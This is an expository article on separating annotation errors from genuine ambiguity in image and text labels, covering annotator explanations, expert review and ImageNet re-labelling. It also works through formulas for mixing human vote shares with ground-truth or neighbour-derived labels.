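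In one pair, a newspaper's price for preprints could be "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece" according to the first sentence, and the cost was up to $5 according to the second. One annotator answered true, one answered false and two answered neither. The annotators who answered true and false later rejected their own explanations. That left only "neither", which fits because the lowest price doesn't determine the highest. However, two other annotators had accepted the explanation for "false", so a rule based on other people's judgments would have kept it.

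Annotators rejected 221 of the 1,933 explanations they had written, which removed 129 of the 878 distinct labels, or 15%. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.35 to 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the pairs still had an average of 1.5 valid labels. Some of the disagreement was therefore error, but much of it remained after the annotators reviewed their explanations.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report errors on 37.6% of the pairs, which doesn't fit their definition of an error, because the 129 wrong labels can affect at most 129 of the 500 pairs (26%). The higher figure probably includes every pair on which someone rejected an explanation, even if another explanation for the same label wasn't rejected.

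The procedure catches slips and hasty readings, but an annotator who misunderstands something will usually go on accepting their own explanation. Requiring approval from at least two of the three other annotators removed more labels, leaving 642. This stricter rule can catch a misunderstanding that the other annotators don't share, but it can also remove a legitimate minority reading.

For pictures, written reasons could distinguish error from ambiguity when the votes look the same. Someone might write "no antlers, so it is a horse", and a judge who knows that female deer usually lack antlers can reject that reason. "A brown body on long legs" fits both animals. If nobody can give a reason that favours one animal, the picture is probably ambiguous. This evidence is imperfect because people often recognise an animal at a glance and can't say how.

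Annotators' reasons can also expose disagreement about what a class name covers. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017), in *Revolt*, point out that unclear guidelines lead people to interpret the same concept differently. Screening workers doesn't solve this and can get honest ones rejected.

No image study seems to have used the full VariErr procedure, but two have used parts of it. Newman, Wang and colleagues, in *Evidence Humans Provide When Explaining Data-Labeling Decisions*, asked 75 people to label 20 photographs and justify each label in their own words. Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, used two rounds. In the first, 19 people judged whether a label applied to a photograph, and could say they were unsure. In the second, 14 others reviewed the photograph-label pairs on which people had disagreed with each other or with a vision model. They judged whether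 the model was right and, if not, chose from seven kinds of error.

The most common explanation was visual similarity, such as a bat looking like a bird. After both rounds, 38.5% of the 10,668 pairs still lacked a two-thirds majority for yes or no. Contestants had picked the photographs to expose errors by vision models, so this rate is not typical. The second group was also explaining a model's mistakes, so nobody had the chance to withdraw their own label.

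Discussion can improve on separate judgments. *Cicero* (2018) describes a system in which workers write justifications for their answers, then argue over several turns. This makes them more likely to settle on the correct answer. It could help with a recognisable deer if one participant knows what to look for. When the picture doesn't show enough to decide, pressure to agree could produce false certainty.

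Language models might reduce the cost of collecting this evidence. GPT-4 was the best automatic method for detecting the errors in VariErr, though it did worse than people. *EVADE* (2025) examines whether language models can also write and check the explanations.

### Doubt and response time

An "unsure" option, like the one in the re-annotated digits, records doubt that a forced choice hides. It misses slips, which people don't notice, and confusions they are confident about. An "unsure" answer can also reflect the viewer's ignorance rather than ambiguity in the image. For example, a person who has seldom seen deer may be unsure about a recognisable one. *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images* (2026) cites a study in which annotators' sense of ambiguity depended on how familiar they were with the data and did not match their performance.

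Response times have a similar weakness. People take longer over difficult pictures, whether the difficulty comes from lost detail or from their own lack of knowledge. Times are more useful for finding slips, because a very fast wrong answer on a picture that everyone else gets right is probably careless. If most people quickly give the same wrong answer, the picture is more likely to be misleading than undecidable. CIFAR-10H includes response times, but its workers were told to answer quickly, so speed is weak evidence of confidence there.

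### Experts and confirmed diagnoses

Experts can detect a confusion that ordinary annotators share. Volkov and colleagues cite a finding that, for closely related categories, one expert label is better than the average of ten crowd labels. If zoologists shown only the small picture reliably identify the deer, the picture contained enough information and the crowd misread it. If the zoologists also disagree, the picture is more likely to be ambiguous, although experts can have confusions of their own.

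Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, had five reviewers examine 676 apparent mistakes by a large network on ImageNet. They concluded that 298 of these (44%) were not clear mistakes, because either the network's answer was right or debatable or the recorded label was faulty. The reviewers discussed every new prediction they disagreed on, and sometimes the outcome changed because of one person's evidence, which a simple majority vote would have missed.

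Some of their evidence came from outside the picture. In one case the network had predicted "taxi" for a yellow car with no other obvious sign of being one. The reviewers recognised a bridge in the background, identified the city and found photographs of its taxis, which matched the car. Volkov and colleagues similarly corrected a snake's label from Saharan horned viper to sidewinder after tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The two species look almost identical to non-experts. Such research can establish the right label without showing that a viewer could have identified it from the picture.

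In medicine, biopsies provide similar outside evidence because they examine tissue rather than a photograph. Suppose doctors split 60–40 in favour of melanoma on each of 100 skin photographs that look alike. If biopsies find melanoma in 95 of the patients, the photographs are much less ambiguous than the split suggests, and the minority votes are mostly wrong. If biopsies find it in 60, the split matches the real uncertainty, at least for anyone who can't tell the photographs apart.

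Even then, the photographs might contain a sign that the doctors overlook. Researchers could train a network on the biopsy results and test it on new photographs of the same kind. If it separated the melanomas from the rest, the photographs must have contained the information needed to do so. If it failed, that would be weaker evidence that the information was missing, because another network or a better-trained doctor might succeed.

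Even without biopsies, experts can sort images by how far each one determines the diagnosis. In *Imperfect and uncertain labels in computer vision*, Gala quotes a dermatologist's assessment of 504 randomly chosen skin images.

| Dermatologist's judgment | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Clearly shows the recorded condition | 69.0% |
| May show it, but needs further tests | 19.2% |
| Resembles it, but is not clearly diagnostic | 6.3% |
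| Has the wrong label | 3.4% |
| Other | 2.0% |

The diagnosis was unclear from about a quarter of the images, more than seven times the number with labels that the dermatologist considered wrong. The true number of wrong labels could be higher, because some of the inconclusive images may have wrong labels that only a test would reveal. A second dermatologist confirmed the error rate, but two people looking at the same photographs can miss the same errors.

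### More time or a sharper picture

Giving people more time with the same picture tests whether haste caused the disagreement. If an unhurried group agreed that a picture showed a deer when the CIFAR-10H workers had split on it, the small picture must have contained enough information to identify the animal. If the split remained, the picture might be too ambiguous to label, or people might not know which details matter.

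A sharper version of a picture can reveal its true class but not why people mislabelled the small version. Shrinking the picture may have erased the difference between a deer and a horse, or left it visible but easy to overlook. Volkov and colleagues found a related problem in ImageNet, where annotators could identify some tiny objects only from context and after zooming in. The labels depended on how hard each person looked, so the researchers asked annotators instead to label objects that stand out at first sight.

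For a better test, researchers could shrink a set of sharp photographs and let one group study the small and sharp versions side by side. This group and an untrained group would then label new small pictures. If the trained group did much better on deer that others call horses, those deer were recognisable. If it did no better, the small pictures probably don't contain a clue that people can learn to use.

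### Wrong labels and several right ones

In large photographs, people can also disagree because more than one answer is right. ImageNet's original procedure hid this because, as Tsipras and colleagues explain, annotators saw one proposed class and selected the pictures that contained it, without knowing the other classes. They could accept a picture of one terrier breed as another, or a picture whose main object was something else.

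Tsipras and colleagues therefore asked new annotators to choose one label for each distinct object. If one person answers "Scotch terrier" and "soccer ball" and another answers "toy terrier" and "soccer ball", the picture contains two objects and they disagree only about the dog. In 650 of the 2,156 pictures with several objects, most annotators chose a main object other than the one ImageNet recorded.

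In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) showed people each image with up to eight possible labels side by side. Five people rated each label, answering "yes" or "no" if they were at least 95% sure and "maybe" otherwise. Comparing the options makes some errors obvious. For example, "passenger car" can seem acceptable until "school bus" appears beside it.

Volkov and colleagues had seven trained annotators re-examine all 50,000 validation images and draw a box around each noticeable object. The table compares the classes the annotators found with the original labels.

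| New labels | Original label is among them | Original label is not among them |
|---|---|---|
| One class | 28,685 (57%) | 2,763 (6%) |
| Several classes | 15,279 (31%) | 1,387 (3%) |
| No ImageNet class | – | 1,886 (4%) |

About 12% of the images have wrong labels (the sum of the right-hand column), while 31% have a correct label that is only one of several. Annotators may split between "computer mouse" and "desk" on a picture that shows both, even though both labels are correct and it is clear what the objects are.

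Such re-labelling does not settle which original labels are wrong. Guo compared the two sets of new labels and found that they agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of images, but most of this agreement is on labels that are right according to both sets. Guo counts 11.1% of the original labels as wrong according to one set and 15.7% according to the other. The label is therefore wrong according to both sets for only about 6% of images, and according to at least one for about 20%. Some of the difference comes from the labelling rules, such as which objects count as noticeable.

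People can also be biased towards accepting the label they are shown. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), which re-annotates four collections of street and everyday scenes, corrects its soft labels for this bias and collects 11 more answers for each ambiguous object.

Since expert review is expensive, networks can help choose which images to review. Guo looked at the images that all 66 ordinary ImageNet classifiers got wrong according to the original labels. Of those with a definite new label, 61% had a wrong original label, and 26% had a correct one but showed several objects. This method would miss a confusion that the networks had learned from the labels, because their answers would match the wrong labels.

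Guo reports that the majority label differs from the recorded label on 0.8% of CIFAR-10H pictures, or about 80. (The earlier estimate of 125 assumed that the wrong class leads by 40 points on average. With 80 pictures, the average lead must be 60 to 70 points.) Guo counts the recorded label as wrong in all these cases, but some may be recognisable deer that most people misread. A panel could review all 80 in a day or so.

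### Mixing in the ground-truth label

The simplest way to use such evidence in training is to combine the votes with the ground-truth label. If $p$ is the human label distribution, $e_y$ the one-hot ground-truth label and $w$ a weight between 0 and 1, the new target is

$$p^{(w)} = (1-w)\,p + w\,e_y .$$

Suppose a picture recorded as a deer has vote shares of 0.55 for horse, 0.40 for deer and 0.05 for dog. Deer becomes the top class when

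$$(1-w)\,0.40 + w > (1-w)\,0.55, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w > \frac{0.15}{1.15} \approx 0.13 .$$

| Weight on the ground truth | Deer | Horse | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

If the wrong class leads by $d$, the ground-truth label needs a weight above $d/(1+d)$ to come out on top, so a weight above 0.5 is always enough. The wrong class's average lead in CIFAR-10H is 60 to 70 points, which requires a weight of about 0.4. A weight of 0.13 would therefore correct only the narrowest wrong majorities.

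The mixture keeps much of the information that the votes add. Horse stays eleven times as likely as dog, and disputed pictures still have softer targets than clear ones. But a small weight corrects the decision without removing much of the unjustified doubt. At a weight of 0.20, a clearly recognisable deer still has a target of 0.44 for horse.

The method assumes that the ground-truth label is more reliable than the votes where they conflict. If a horse has been recorded as a deer and all 51 people answer horse, giving the recorded label a weight of 0.20 wrongly assigns 0.20 to deer, though horse still ranks first. With a weight above 0.5, deer would rank first. For ImageNet's animals, Beyer and colleagues similarly counted the original label as a sixth rater because it indirectly drew on expert websites. They combined the ratings with the Dawid–Skene method, so the label's influence depended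 on its estimated reliability rather than on a fixed weight.

On undecidable pictures, a single ground-truth label looks too certain, but the effect can average out. If 60% of many similar blurry pictures show deer, their ground-truth labels average 0.60 for deer, and the best output for the group is

$$(1-w)\,\bar p + w\,P(\text{deer} \mid x),$$

where $\bar p$ is their average vote share for deer. With unlimited pictures and correct labels, $w = 1$ would be ideal, because the votes could only add human error. Since soft labels help most when pictures are scarce, the best weight should rise with the number of training pictures.

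With evidence about individual pictures, each picture can have its own weight. If a panel finds that the deer in a picture is recognisable, the picture's weight can be 1. If the panel finds the picture undecidable and the vote shares seem realistic, the weight can be 0. If the panel can only estimate that a fraction $u$ of similar pictures is undecidable, the weight is $1-u$. For a deer with a 60–40 vote and $u = 0.5$, this gives the target of 0.80 worked out earlier.

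If an annotator later withdraws a vote as a slip, developers can remove it and recalculate the shares. If a picture contains several objects, they can replace the softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, so that raising the probability of "desk" doesn't lower the probability of "mouse".

### Labels from similar pictures

Sometimes there is only one doubtful label per picture and nobody to ask. The neighbour method of Lim and colleagues can then supply a soft label. It combines the picture's own label $\tilde y$ with $r$, the label shares among the 100 pictures that CLIP represents most similarly:

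$$\tilde p = \alpha\, e_{\tilde y} + (1-\alpha)\, r, \qquad \alpha = 0.30 .$$

This mixture has the same form as the previous one, but here the label may be wrong and the neighbours are used to correct it. If a deer is labelled horse, deer becomes the top class only if its share among the neighbours exceeds that of horse by more than $0.30/0.70$, or about 43 percentage points. If all 100 neighbours are labelled deer or horse, at least 72 must be labelled deer.

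On CIFAR-10 with 35% of labels wrong in clusters, the reported gain was about one point, which is larger than the variation across the three runs of each method. When the wrong labels were near class boundaries instead, the gain was only 0.2 points. When most neighbours have wrong labels, averaging them reinforces the error. With 70% of labels wrong in clusters, the method reached 19.1% accuracy, slightly above the 18.6% of the method it builds on but well below the 27.2% of ordinary training.

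The test also favours the method, because Lim and colleagues used CLIP's representations both to place the artificial errors and to find the neighbours. They did not report results on the human labels of CIFAR-10N, where the mistakes may depend on features that CLIP represents differently.

Neighbour labels can also add CLIP's own confusions to the targets. Suppose CLIP represents a moose as more similar to horses than to deer. Most of the moose's neighbours are then correctly labelled horses, and the new target moves towards horse even if the original label was deer. Using the full votes for the neighbouring pictures would reduce the effect of slips, but it would not correct a mistake that people make on all of those pictures. Before relying on the method, developers could have experts check a sample of the pictures whose top class it changes, particularly where CLIP's neighbours and the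 human votes favour the same wrong class.
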